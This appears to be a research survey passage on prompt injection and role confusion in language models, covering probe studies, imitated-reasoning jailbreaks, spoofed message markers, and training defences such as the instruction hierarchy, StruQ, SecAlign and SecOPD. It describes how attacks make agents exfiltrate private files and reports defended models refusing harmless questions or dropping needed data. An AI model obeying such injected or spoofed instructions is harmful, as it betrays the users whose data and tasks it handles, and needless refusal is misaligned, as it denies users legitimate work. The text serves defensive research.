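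The obvious way to train such a probe is on real conversations, but there the user label always comes with text that sounds like a user, and the probe could learn either. Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of web text per model and put each passage under every role label in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The wording is the same under all five, so the probe can only learn what the label does to the activations. For a token with activations $h$, it gives each role $r$ a probability:

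$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_{s} e^{w_s \cdot h + b_s}}$$

The weights $w$ and $b$ come from training. Below, a text's "user score" is the average of $P(\text{user} \mid h)$ over its tokens, and scores for the other roles are calculated the same way.

Ye and colleagues first applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning. When they removed all the labels, it still scored 83%. When they put the entire conversation into a single user message, it scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. So the probes, which had learned only from labels, also responded to style, and in this conversation style outweighed the label.

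Ye and colleagues repeated the test on four open models with 200 real conversations. Text written by users had a user score of 84–99.7% under the user label. When the researchers moved it into a tool message, where an injected command would appear, its user score was still 76–88% and its tool score never exceeded 20%. If the models had gone by the label, the user score would have been near zero. The label had even less effect on text in the assistant's style, which had an assistant score of 85–98% inside a tool message.

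Ye and colleagues' data do not fully support their conclusion that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal representation. The label had some effect on gpt-oss-20b, where it lowered the user score from 99.7% to 87.6% and raised the tool score from 0% to 9.3%. A probe of this kind also detects only one pattern in the activations. The true label may be stored in another pattern, which the model may or may not use.

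### Imitated reasoning

If a model recognises roles by style, an attacker could gain the authority of any role by imitating its style. Ye and colleagues tested this with the role that a model has most reason to trust, its own reasoning. They had another language model write a passage that imitated the target model's reasoning and concluded that the attacker's request was permissible. They then put this passage into a user message or a web page.

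Putting the imitated reasoning in a user message is a jailbreak. Without it, six OpenAI models complied with 0–4% of 313 harmful requests. With it, the GPT-5 models complied with 17–52%, and o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models complied with over 80%. Putting the imitated reasoning in a web page is an indirect prompt injection. The user asked an agent to summarise a page that contained a command to upload a private file. The command alone succeeded in 0–2% of 100 attempts on most of the models and in 26% on gpt-oss-20b. With the imitated reasoning, it succeeded in 56–70%.

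The models might have found the argument convincing, so Ye and colleagues varied the argument and the style separately. Absurd justifications, such as one based on the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones, with average success rates of 60% and 63%. But when they kept the argument and rewrote it in ordinary prose, success fell from 61% to 10%. Changing only the clipped sentence structure lowered it to 26%, and replacing one common two-word phrase lowered it to 42%. (They give these last figures for gpt-oss-20b, although that model's rate in the main test was over 80%, so they may be averages.)

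The probe scores changed in the same direction. On gpt-oss-20b, the imitation had a reasoning score of 79%, higher than the 68% for the model's real reasoning. When the imitation was rewritten in ordinary prose, its reasoning score was 29% and its user score rose to 63%. The user score should be high, because the text was in a user message. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% where the reasoning score was lowest to 90% where it was highest. However, half of these attempts used the imitated style and half used the rewritten version, so much of the rise may be due to the difference between the two versions.

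### A thousand attempts on one agent

This problem is smaller in the test of ordinary injections. Ye and colleagues wrote one fixed command to upload a private file and framed it in 212 ways. Some framings stated in plain words who was speaking, others used message headers from other models' chat formats, either copied exactly or slightly altered, and 30 gave no hint of a role. They planted the framed commands in Wikipedia pages, had an agent running on gpt-oss-20b summarise the pages, and measured the user score of the command's tokens, excluding the framing.

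Across 1,000 attempts, the agent carried out the command 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% in the group with the highest. Simply claiming that the text came from the user was effective at raising the score. Such claims made up 24% of the framings but all of the top 5%.

Perhaps these framings just make better attacks, and the user score rises along with their success without contributing to it. To check, Ye and colleagues fitted a regression that takes account of the claimed role:

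$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,u + 0.84\,[\text{claims to be user}] - 0.64\,[\text{claims to be tool}]$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the attack succeeds, $u$ is the user score on a scale from 0 to 1, and each bracket equals 1 if the framing makes that claim and 0 otherwise. Raising the user score by 0.1 while holding the claimed role constant multiplies the odds of success by $e^{0.601}$, or about 1.8. The score therefore predicts success better than the claimed role alone.

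This makes role confusion a plausible cause, but a framing could still affect the user score and the model's compliance separately, for instance by making the command stand out more from the web page. Ye and colleagues changed only the text, and a more direct test would keep the text fixed and change the activations that the probe measures.

### Imitation markers on current models

Edelman and colleagues combined attacks on wording and structure. Their injections contain ordinary text that resembles the end of the tool result, followed by what looks like a new user message. These injections would fail against a model that accepted only real markers.

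They ran over a hundred random pairs of tasks per model on AgentDojo's email and calendar workplace. The control rates show how often the model did the attacker's task when the user asked for it once the ordinary one was done. They also built a test with 24 tasks, any of which could be the user's or the attacker's, so that a model would have little reason to refuse one because of its content. Apart from the control rates and the ratio, all figures are percentages of attacked tasks in which the model did what the attacker wanted.

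| Model | Their own test: injected | AgentDojo: injected | AgentDojo: user asks (control) | AgentDojo: ratio of injected to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 47.8 | 49.8 | 96.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 22.0 | 34.8 | 63.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 29.7 | 28.6 | 103.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | 43.2 | 65.5 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 61.7 | 66.6 | 92.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.5 | 45.2 | 46.9 | 96.3 |
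| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.5 | – | – | – |

A ratio near 100 means the model was about as willing to do a task for the attacker as for the user. Edelman and colleagues doubt that Opus 5 really prefers injected requests, since its ratio is within the margin of error of 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted more than a quarter of the attacks in Edelman and colleagues' own test but hardly any on AgentDojo, so its resistance depends on the setting.

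These results assume the permissive attacker described earlier, who can put any characters into a tool result. Edelman and colleagues also tested two stricter set-ups. With AgentDojo's standard output format, which escapes some characters, the attack still reached 86.6% of the control rate on GPT-5.4 but did not work on Opus 5. With another common format, with line breaks and quotation marks escaped, it reached 82.6% on GPT-5.4 and 83.6% on Opus 5. Escaping can help, but the attack can work without full control over the characters.

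To find out which cues the models were using, Edelman and colleagues gave them a "who said what" test. They chose a few words that occur exactly once in a conversation, asked the model whether the message containing them was a tool result, and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". To test misleading wording, they merged several real messages into one, so that a passage in the middle sounded like one role but belonged to another. To test imitation markers, they filled all the messages with random web text, so that wording gave no clue, and then added the style of imitation that worked best on each model.

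Misleading wording hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation markers did. On GPT-5.4, misleading wording was more effective than imitation markers. Models that resisted one kind of cue well seemed to resist the other poorly, but the results changed with the phrasing of the question, and Edelman and colleagues think the trade-off is weaker than it first appears.

### Training against one cue

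Such a trade-off could come from training. Edelman and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on artificial conversations in which users, tools and assistants use the same words at different frequencies. The distribution of words in the assistant's reply depends on whether the previous message came from a user or a tool, so the network's predictions show which role it has assigned to that message.

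Training had three stages. In pretraining, 90% of the conversations had no markers and 10% had plain-text ones. In instruction tuning, special tokens separated the messages. In adversarial training, half of the conversations contained a message worded as if it came from the wrong role, and the correct reply still matched the message's true role.

After instruction tuning, the networks were nearly perfect on ordinary conversations and on imitation markers, but misleading wording caused errors. Adversarial training mostly fixed this but made the networks vulnerable to imitation markers, and attacks that combined the two remained almost as effective as before. The attention patterns suggest that the networks had stopped using the message's wording and instead relied on the latest role word at the start of a message, without checking whether the marker before it was real. The adversarial training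 examples discouraged reliance on wording, but none showed an imitation marker leading to a wrong answer.

Edelman and colleagues then tried the same thing on Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that got every injected case in their "who said what" test wrong. They fine-tuned one copy on misleading wording and another on imitation markers, and tested both on attacks left out of training. The copy trained on wording got all the new wording attacks right, but it still failed every time on imitations of Qwen's own markers and was right on only 36.2% of other imitations. The copy trained on markers got all the marker attacks right and every wording attack wrong. The test only measures whether a model can tell who sent a message, so it doesn't show how either copy would behave as an agent. But these results fit those on current models, which resist many older injections and still fall for well-made role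 spoofing.

### Position and message boundaries

Position in the context is another shortcut. The system message normally comes first, so a model that gives priority to whatever is near the start will usually be right. According to Ye and colleagues, *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning a model to keep roles apart can teach it to rely on position without really learning the roles.

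Ye and colleagues found the same pattern with their probes on gpt-oss-20b. They removed the labels from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly labelled system message 100 tokens in. Unlabelled text at the beginning had a system score close to 100%, and the score fell steadily from there. The labelled system message scored only about 5%.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, examined models' behaviour instead of their activations. A system message usually differs from a user message in its position, its role and wording that identifies it as the operator's policy. They varied these three things separately while keeping the text of the conflicting instructions fixed. Some of these instructions, for example, were about how to capitalise field names. They collected nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open models, most of them run both with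 and without reasoning, for a total of 26 settings.

Of the replies that followed either instruction, 72–95% followed the first when both were in one message. Putting them in separate messages lowered that share by 20 to 61 percentage points, and in 16 of the 26 settings the models then followed the later instruction more often than the first. The Qwen 3 models followed an operator's instruction at the start of the system message in only 6–17% of its conflicts with later instructions, compared with 63% for gpt-oss-20b and 76% for gpt-oss-120b. However, gpt-oss-20b often took no action, and counting those replies lowers its figure to 35%.

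When Laddha and colleagues put the operator's instruction last, it won about 88% of the time on the gpt-oss models as a genuine developer message, but only 54–63% of the time as a user message attributed to the operator. The true role therefore made a large difference to gpt-oss-20b even late in the context, even though Ye and colleagues' probes found almost no trace of the system label there. The comparison isn't exact, because gpt-oss has separate system and developer roles, but it suggests that a low probe score doesn't mean the label has stopped affecting the model.

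A genuine label can also make an instruction less effective. In all 26 settings where the task involved calling a tool or writing a file, an operator's instruction at the start did 6 to 49 points worse as a real system or developer message than as a user message with the same text. The tool descriptions may be the reason, since chat templates put them in that message too, and formatting tasks without tools showed no such drop.

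Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave eight models 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in JSON or in plain prose, with one in the system message and the other in the user's. The models followed the system message between 10% and 96% of the time. As a baseline, the researchers put both instructions in a single user message and measured how often the models followed the first. Compared with this baseline, moving the first instruction to the system message made models follow it more often on Gemma-4-31B (by 45 percentage points) and gpt-oss-20b (by 20). It made almost no difference on two models and lowered the rate by 15 to 29 points on three, which the researchers call "anti-hierarchy" models.

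Laddha and colleagues' results suggest a more mundane explanation for the drop. The comparison changes the number of messages as well as the role, and splitting two instructions across messages can be enough to make a model favour the later one, which here is the user's. This is only a guess, because the 14 models they tested didn't include the anti-hierarchy models, two Llamas and Qwen2.5-7B.

Even a change of language can act as a cue. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that 12 of 13 models obeyed the higher-ranked instruction more often when it was in a different language from the lower-ranked one, though the average gain was only 3.0 percentage points.

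### Misreading a role or ignoring it

Ye and colleagues think style dominates, while Edelman and colleagues think the mixture of cues varies from model to model. Part of the disagreement comes from what each group tested. Ye and colleagues set natural style against the true label in four open models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. They didn't probe Gemini 3.6 Flash, on which misleading wording almost never worked. In their own data, models also responded to plain claims of identity, copied message headers and position. A varying mixture therefore fits both sets of results better than style alone.

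It is less clear how widely the account of what happens inside the model applies. Outside researchers can't read the activations of closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, so they can study only how those models behave. The 1,000 agent attempts and the result on system messages come only from gpt-oss-20b.

It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it mistakes the supplier's line for Dana's or knows the line is the supplier's and obeys anyway. Edelman and colleagues found some evidence that models make the mistake. When they asked Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B who had sent various parts of a conversation, the models misattributed parts of tool results only where an injection had fooled them. But such answers are easy to manipulate. When Edelman and colleagues added an instruction to the injection about how to answer such questions, Gemma almost always named the tool correctly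 and still fell for the injection.

The probes of Balp-Straffon and colleagues predict which of the conflicting instructions a model will follow. On Llama-3.1-8B, they had a balanced accuracy of 97%, compared with 80% for a classifier given only which instructions conflicted and how they were worded. Edelman and colleagues also cite these probes as evidence that models represent where instructions come from, but that is not what the probes predict. They could be just as accurate on a model that recognised the system message but followed the user.

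Balp-Straffon and colleagues ran the kind of test that is missing for role probes, changing Llama's activations during generation to push it towards obeying the system message. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance only from 13% to 16%. An average of four other probes, each trained on a single conflict, raised it to 53%. So a probe can be accurate without picking up what drives the behaviour. The role probes could have the same problem, although Edelman and colleagues have since found that probes trained on whole artificial conversations detect role spoofing well.

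Ye and colleagues also tried to predict when gpt-oss-20b would let a user's instruction override the system's. In 160 conflicts, the ratio of system score to user score gave an AUC of 0.74, meaning it ranked a random override above a random non-override 74% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and counting tokens gave 59%. The ratio therefore partly predicts overrides, but in many conflicts the model could still identify the roles correctly and follow the user.

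It is also unclear how much role confusion explains injections that imitate no one. The Lisbon line doesn't claim to be from Dana and contains nothing that looks like a message marker. Ye and colleagues would say that a command sounds like a user because it is a command. In Laddha and colleagues' experiments, models often followed a plain instruction in a tool result instead of the user's. Without reasoning, Qwen3-14B followed the user in only 53% of the replies that followed either instruction, and gpt-oss-20b did so in 77%. The models may have mistaken the tool's instruction for the user's. But the tool had read a configuration file, which is a reasonable place to find instructions, so the models may instead have identified the source correctly and still followed the instruction. Dana's assistant could likewise identify the supplier as the author of the Lisbon line and still add the sentence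 to her summary.

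## Training models to ignore instructions in data

Ordinary training examples don't teach a model whose instructions to follow, so developers have to add examples where the data contains an instruction to do something the user didn't ask for. They also have to decide what the right response is and how to reward it. Much of the work since 2024 has tried to find out what earlier training sets taught models by accident.

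### The instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposed training models to prioritize instructions by their source. The developer's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own output and finally tool output. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is "aligned", meaning that it fits the goals and rules of the higher-ranked ones, as when a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot to speak Spanish. An instruction is "misaligned" if it contradicts a higher-ranked one or has nothing to do with it, and the model should ignore it, or refuse if it can't continue.

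For aligned instructions, Wallace and colleagues had a language model write composite requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts. They put the parts into messages of different ranks and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they usually trained the model to respond as if it had never seen them, which in Dana's case means giving the plain summary.

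To generate injections for web pages, they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to plant instructions in search results, rewarding it when it confused the original model. They again trained the original model to give the response it had given before the instructions were planted. They treated every instruction in a search result as misaligned, which is simpler than their own definition. That definition counts a link telling the reader to click for a basketball score as aligned, and presumably also a bill that says where to send the money.

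Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a copy trained without the data. The largest gain in robustness was 63%, against attempts to extract the system message. Robustness also improved by up to 34% against attacks left out of training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. However, the model more often refused harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, and the researchers thought it was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

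OpenAI then used the method in GPT-4o mini. The security researcher Johann Rehberger tested that model over a weekend and concluded that system instructions were still not a security boundary. Willison reports in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* that Rehberger found the method had little effect on common injection techniques.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) announced a newer version in March 2026, and Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe it in detail. The ranking is now system, developer, user, tool. To define it formally, they start with the set $\mathcal{B}_0$ of all possible responses and work down the ranks. If $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank $i$, then

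$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if some response is in both sets} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A lower-ranked instruction therefore applies whenever a response can satisfy both it and everything above it. Read literally, this rule wrongly requires the model to end Dana's summary with the Lisbon sentence, because that summary would satisfy both her request and the supplier's. Wallace and colleagues avoid this result by counting unrelated instructions as misaligned. The formal rule gives the right answer only if Dana's request means "a summary and nothing else", or if the developer has said that tool output has no authority.

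Each training task has a higher-ranked instruction that a short Python program can check, for example that the response must be valid JSON or must never reveal a certain PIN. The tasks are deliberately easy, so a failure usually means the model followed the wrong instruction. Another model, which has no safety guardrails, writes the lower-ranked message. It tries a message on the current version of the model in training, gets the result of the check, and revises the message until it has used all its allowed attempts. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model in training for responses that pass. The attacks get harder to resist as that model improves, which makes this a form of adversarial training.

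Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the developer has said is not confidential. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the model refused more harmless requests. Its score on tests for needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on a safety benchmark fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A high robustness score can therefore come partly from needless refusals.

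With the full training set, GPT-5-Mini's average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's own fixed set of injections against agents, it rose from 44% to 100%. The training also made the model slightly worse at ordinary conversation, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attacks as they went. The bounties usually totaled $510 for each combination of model and task type. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. The rate fell to 7.1% when the trained model also checked its own responses for violations. But the task types were the same as in training, and none involved an agent reading a poisoned email. Guo and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished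 model. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed throughout training.

### A reserved channel for data

An instruction hierarchy has to teach the model when to follow a lower-ranked instruction. *StruQ* uses a simpler rule and teaches the model to follow no instructions in the data. The prompt has one part for instructions and another for data, each behind its own reserved marker. Ordinary software, called the front end, assembles the prompt and deletes any reserved markers from the data. The developer instruction-tunes a base model on examples, some of which have an instruction planted in the data. The target is the response to the genuine instruction, and the loss is the same as in ordinary instruction tuning.

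Models trained this way resisted hand-written attacks well. They did worse against GCG, an attack that uses the model's own weights to search for a string of tokens that makes the attacker's preferred response more likely. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG succeeded against StruQ more than 50% of the time. This is a demanding test because it assumes the attacker has a copy of the model and can spend more than 30 minutes on each example.

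They suspect the loss is the cause, since it has no term for the response the attacker wants. For an image classifier with a few labels, raising the probability of the right label is nearly the same as lowering the probabilities of the wrong ones. But a language model has so many possible responses that the attacker's can stay fairly likely while the right one becomes more likely.

SecAlign therefore trains on triples. Each has a prompt $x$ with a planted instruction, a desirable response $y_w$ to the genuine instruction, and an undesirable response $y_l$ to the planted one. Nobody has to label anything by hand, because a program can make the triples by planting an instruction from one example of an instruction-tuning dataset in the data of another. The model trains with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers also use to train models on human preferences:

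$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the probability under the model being trained, $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

In Dana's case, $x$ contains her request and the supplier's email with the Lisbon line, $y_w$ is the plain summary, and $y_l$ is the answer to the planted request by itself, "Lisbon is lovely in spring." At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. Suppose that training doubles the probability of the summary and makes the Lisbon answer a hundred times less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss becomes

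$$-\log \sigma\big(0.1 \times (\ln 2 + \ln 100)\big) = -\log \sigma(0.530) = 0.463$$

Most of this improvement comes from the $\ln 100$, which StruQ's loss would not count. But DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses have changed relative to each other, so it can also fall while both become less likely.

Chen and colleagues trained five models to ignore two simple types of hand-written injection, then tested them on more sophisticated ones. Hand-written attacks never succeeded. Three kinds of attack optimised by computer against these models mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, and at most 8% of the time on Llama 3 8B.

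### What SecAlign taught by accident

SecAlign's planted instructions always came at the end of the data. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), some of whom had helped develop SecAlign, found in *Meta-SecAlign* that models could solve this training set by ignoring the last instruction in the last message. This shortcut can make an agent ignore its user, because the system message usually contains instructions for using the tools and the user's request is the last instruction in the prompt. When a user asked an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, the model returned an empty response.

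The revised defence training put 45% of the planted instructions at the start of the data and 45% at the end, and used imitation conversation turns for the remaining 10%. It also replaced the old target responses with ones the model had generated before this training. The model's answer to the clean prompt became the desirable response, and its answer to the planted instruction alone became the undesirable one. The model therefore didn't have to learn another model's style while learning to ignore planted instructions.

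Both changes mattered on Llama 3.3 70B. The agent completed 15.5% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks when training used planted instructions only at the end, and the same share when it used random positions but the old responses. With both changes it completed 84.5%, surprisingly well above the undefended model's 59.8%. Attacks succeeded 0% of the time against the two agents that failed most ordinary tasks, 1.9% against the one with both changes, and 14.7% against the undefended model.

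Of these low rates, only Meta-SecAlign's 1.9% is good evidence of resistance, because its agent still completed its tasks. Later attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded much more often, and *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes attacks that exploit the architecture of models trained this way.

### Labelling every token

Special tokens mark only where a message begins and ends, so the model has to infer which message each token belongs to. Wallace and colleagues suggested building a token's rank into its representation. Two later methods do something similar by changing the embedding, the list of numbers that a model looks up for each token before any other processing.

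Instructional segment embeddings, which Tong Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, add a learned vector for the rank of the message. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) compares them to positional embeddings, which represent a token's place in the sequence. If $E(x_t)$ is the ordinary embedding of token $x_t$ and $S(r_t)$ is the vector for its rank $r_t$, the model receives

$$e_t = E(x_t) + S(r_t)$$

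*ASIDE* instead rotates the embeddings of data tokens by a fixed amount and leaves those of instruction tokens alone:

$$e_t = \begin{cases} E(x_t) & \text{if } x_t \text{ is part of an instruction} \\ R\,E(x_t) & \text{if } x_t \text{ is part of the data} \end{cases}$$

The rotation matrix $R$ needs no training. Either way, the model receives a different representation of the same word in Dana's request than in the supplier's email. The software that assembles the prompt sets the label, so the supplier can't change it by imitating Dana's style or writing something that resembles a marker. The model still has to learn from examples not to follow instructions in text labeled as data.

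*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared segment embeddings and ASIDE with Meta-SecAlign on fixed injections that asked a question. The undefended Llama 3.1 8B answered the planted question in 49.1% of cases. The rate fell to 14.0% with segment embeddings, 5.7% with ASIDE and 0.7% with Meta-SecAlign. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 32.2% for the undefended model, 19.3% with segment embeddings and 7.5% with ASIDE. Labelling every token helps, but on this evidence, preference training with ordinary message labels helps more. The comparison did not test injections adapted to the defence.

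### Training against stronger attackers

By 2026, researchers could train a language model to attack a particular defence, and defences trained only on simple injections did badly against such attackers. Three new methods are meant to improve on those defences by changing what the model learns from each training example.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, argue that existing defences are mistaken to rely on recognising injections. An attacker can disguise an injection from a model that has learned what injections look like, but can't change the user's request. Their method, RETA, therefore trains an agent to reason after every tool result about whether its next action follows from that request. For example, if the user asks for a summary of a supplier's email, adding a remark about Lisbon doesn't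 follow from the request, however the supplier words the instruction to add it.

RETA first trains an attacker against an undefended model. An attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat one trick, so RETA records successful strategies and gives the attacker a bonus for injections that those strategies don't cover. The agent then trains on the collected attacks by reinforcement learning. Its reward for the whole task depends on whether it rejects the injected request, completes the user's request, and reasons about whether the two are compatible.

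He et al. tested RETA on AgentDojo with six adaptive attacks that had access to the agent's behaviour but not its weights. The average success rate was 2.92% on Qwen3-4B and 3.75% on Llama 3.1 8B, and no attack reached 10%. They ran each attack on only 40 cases per model, chosen because the model was vulnerable on them, so these averages amount to 7 and 9 successes out of 240. An attack that succeeded in three of 40 cases could still have a true success rate of around 20%.

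RETA's question also misses some attacks. If Dana asks her assistant to pay the supplier's invoice, an attacker can change the account number on it, and paying the new account still follows from her request.

*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) changes the training feedback instead. An injected model often does both the user's task and the planted one, as when Dana's assistant writes a good summary and then adds the Lisbon sentence. SecAlign's triples never include such a mixed response, because $y_l$ answers only the planted request. Reinforcement learning can include it but gives the whole response a single score, whereas SecOPD scores each token separately.

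During training, the model responds to the email with the planted line. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, then reads the email without that line and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the response. The feedback on token $z_t$ is

$$A_t = \log P_{\text{teacher}}(z_t \mid x_{\text{clean}}, z_{<t}) - \log P_\theta(z_t \mid x_{\text{attacked}}, z_{<t})$$

where $z_{<t}$ is the response so far. Suppose the model and the teacher both give "Thursday" a probability of 0.8. The feedback on that word is zero, and training leaves it alone. If the model gives "Lisbon" a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.0001, the feedback is $\ln(0.0001/0.9) = -9.1$, which strongly discourages the word. The rest of the sentence probably gets milder feedback, since the teacher also sees that the response has already mentioned Lisbon.

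Peng and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD, Meta-SecAlign and GRPO, which here gave each whole response one reward. They attacked each copy with PISmith, which uses reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each target. The attacker had ten attempts at each task from SEP, the dataset by Zverev and colleagues. The first three columns of numbers show attack success rates per case, and the last shows the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed when there was no attack, all as percentages.

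| Training | SEP: fixed attacks | SEP: PISmith | AgentDojo: fixed attack | AgentDojo: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 97.9 | 26.7 | 92.8 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9 | 94.0 | 5.5 | 92.8 |
| GRPO | 15.0 | 61.2 | 0.7 | 82.5 |
| SecOPD | 1.3 | 9.0 | 4.7 | 90.7 |

Two of Meta-SecAlign's developers co-wrote the SecOPD paper and had little reason to make Meta-SecAlign look weak, so the 94.0% is fairly credible. The 9.0% is Peng and colleagues' result for their own new defence, SecOPD, and applies only to short text tasks. They attacked agents only with a fixed injection, which worked about as often against SecOPD as against Meta-SecAlign. They don't claim to have solved the problem and expect that future attacks may break their model.

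SecOPD's training had side effects. Peng and colleagues looked at 46 maths problems that only the original model had solved. In 20 of them, the SecOPD model had switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer. The model also learns to reason as if it had seen no injection, so a monitor that checks its reasoning for signs of an attack may find none.

Activation consistency training works inside the model. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, give one copy of a model a clean prompt and another the same prompt with an injection. The two prompts usually end with the same six or so tokens, which close the user's message and open the assistant's. Training makes the activations $h$ at those positions as similar as possible in every layer $\ell$:

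$$L = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{t \in \text{shared tokens}} \left\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{attacked}})[\ell, t] - h_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{clean}})[\ell, t] \right\rVert^2$$

The method takes little compute because training checks only a few positions per example. The alternative is to train the model to reproduce its entire response to the clean prompt, which can include thousands of tokens of reasoning. Shah and colleagues compared the two approaches on five reasoning models, using 500 examples with injections and 500 without.

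An attacker trained against each model by reinforcement learning broke the undefended models nearly every time. On gpt-oss-20b, it succeeded 37.0% of the time after activation training and 57.4% after training on responses. One set of fixed attacks instead succeeded more often after activation training (29.6%) than after response training (4.4%). A developer who had tested only those fixed attacks would have chosen response training, the weaker defence against the trained attacker. On Gemma-4-E4B-it, neither defence held up against the trained attacker.

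The loss constrains the last tokens of the prompt, but the injected text can still directly influence the tokens the model generates afterwards. This may be why the defence sometimes fails. Shah and colleagues tested injections only in single prompts and never gave the model tools.

The results for RETA, SecOPD and activation consistency training against adaptive attacks all come from the methods' own developers, who chose and ran the attacks. These results are promising but provisional until someone else attacks the models. SecOPD's code and model are public, which should make independent testing easier.

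### Refusing harmless text

Training a model to ignore planted instructions can also make it worse at handling text that contains none. Li, Yu and colleagues put two harmless exam questions into one prompt and recorded how often models refused to answer each (*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, January 2026). The table gives the refusal rates, in percent, for questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

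| Model | Training | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral | None | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 |

In SecAlign's training data, an unrelated request near the end of the prompt was always an injection. Treating every such request as an injection is the same shortcut that produced empty responses from agents. Llama 3's accuracy on the second question fell from 62% to 5% after StruQ training. Meta-SecAlign puts injections at random positions, which should reduce the problem, but Li and colleagues used the original SecAlign.

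Other cues had similar effects. Adding a single word common in attacks raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts by up to 50%, while comparable words that aren't common in attacks did not. On topics missing from the defence's training data, accuracy fell by up to 40%. Fixing one cue at a time may not be enough, because Edelman and colleagues' small networks learned to resist misleading wording and then failed on imitation markers.

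### Losing data that the user needs

A defended model can also leave out part of the data without refusing anything, and an attack success rate doesn't measure such omissions. If the supplier's email asks Dana to confirm the new delivery date by Wednesday, for example, her assistant should mention the request in the summary but not send a confirmation on its own.

Hermon and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,168 cases to measure this. In one case, the model is asked to list every university in a text that contains a planted question about which state Stanford is in. A model that answers "California" has followed the question. A model that includes Stanford in its list has treated the question as data, and one that leaves Stanford out has ignored it. They define security as the share of cases in which the model doesn't follow the planted text, and fidelity as the share in which it doesn't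 ignore that text.

None of the 48 configurations tested did well on both fidelity and security. The undefended Llama 3.3 70B had a fidelity of 96.5% but a security of only 47.8%. Meta-SecAlign raised its security to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity to 71.0%. Commercial models mostly fell in between, though Claude Opus 4.6 had a fidelity of only 67.7% and a security of 85.2%.

These scores somewhat overstate the trade-off, because a model that follows the planted question gets credit for fidelity for not ignoring it. Hermon and colleagues also counted how often each model correctly processed the planted text as data. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, Meta-SecAlign raised this share from 50.2% to 67.0%, even though it also raised the share of ignored text from 7.7% to 26.1%. Of the cases where the original model had followed the planted text, Meta-SecAlign turned more than half into correct ones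 and just over a third into ones where the model ignored the text.

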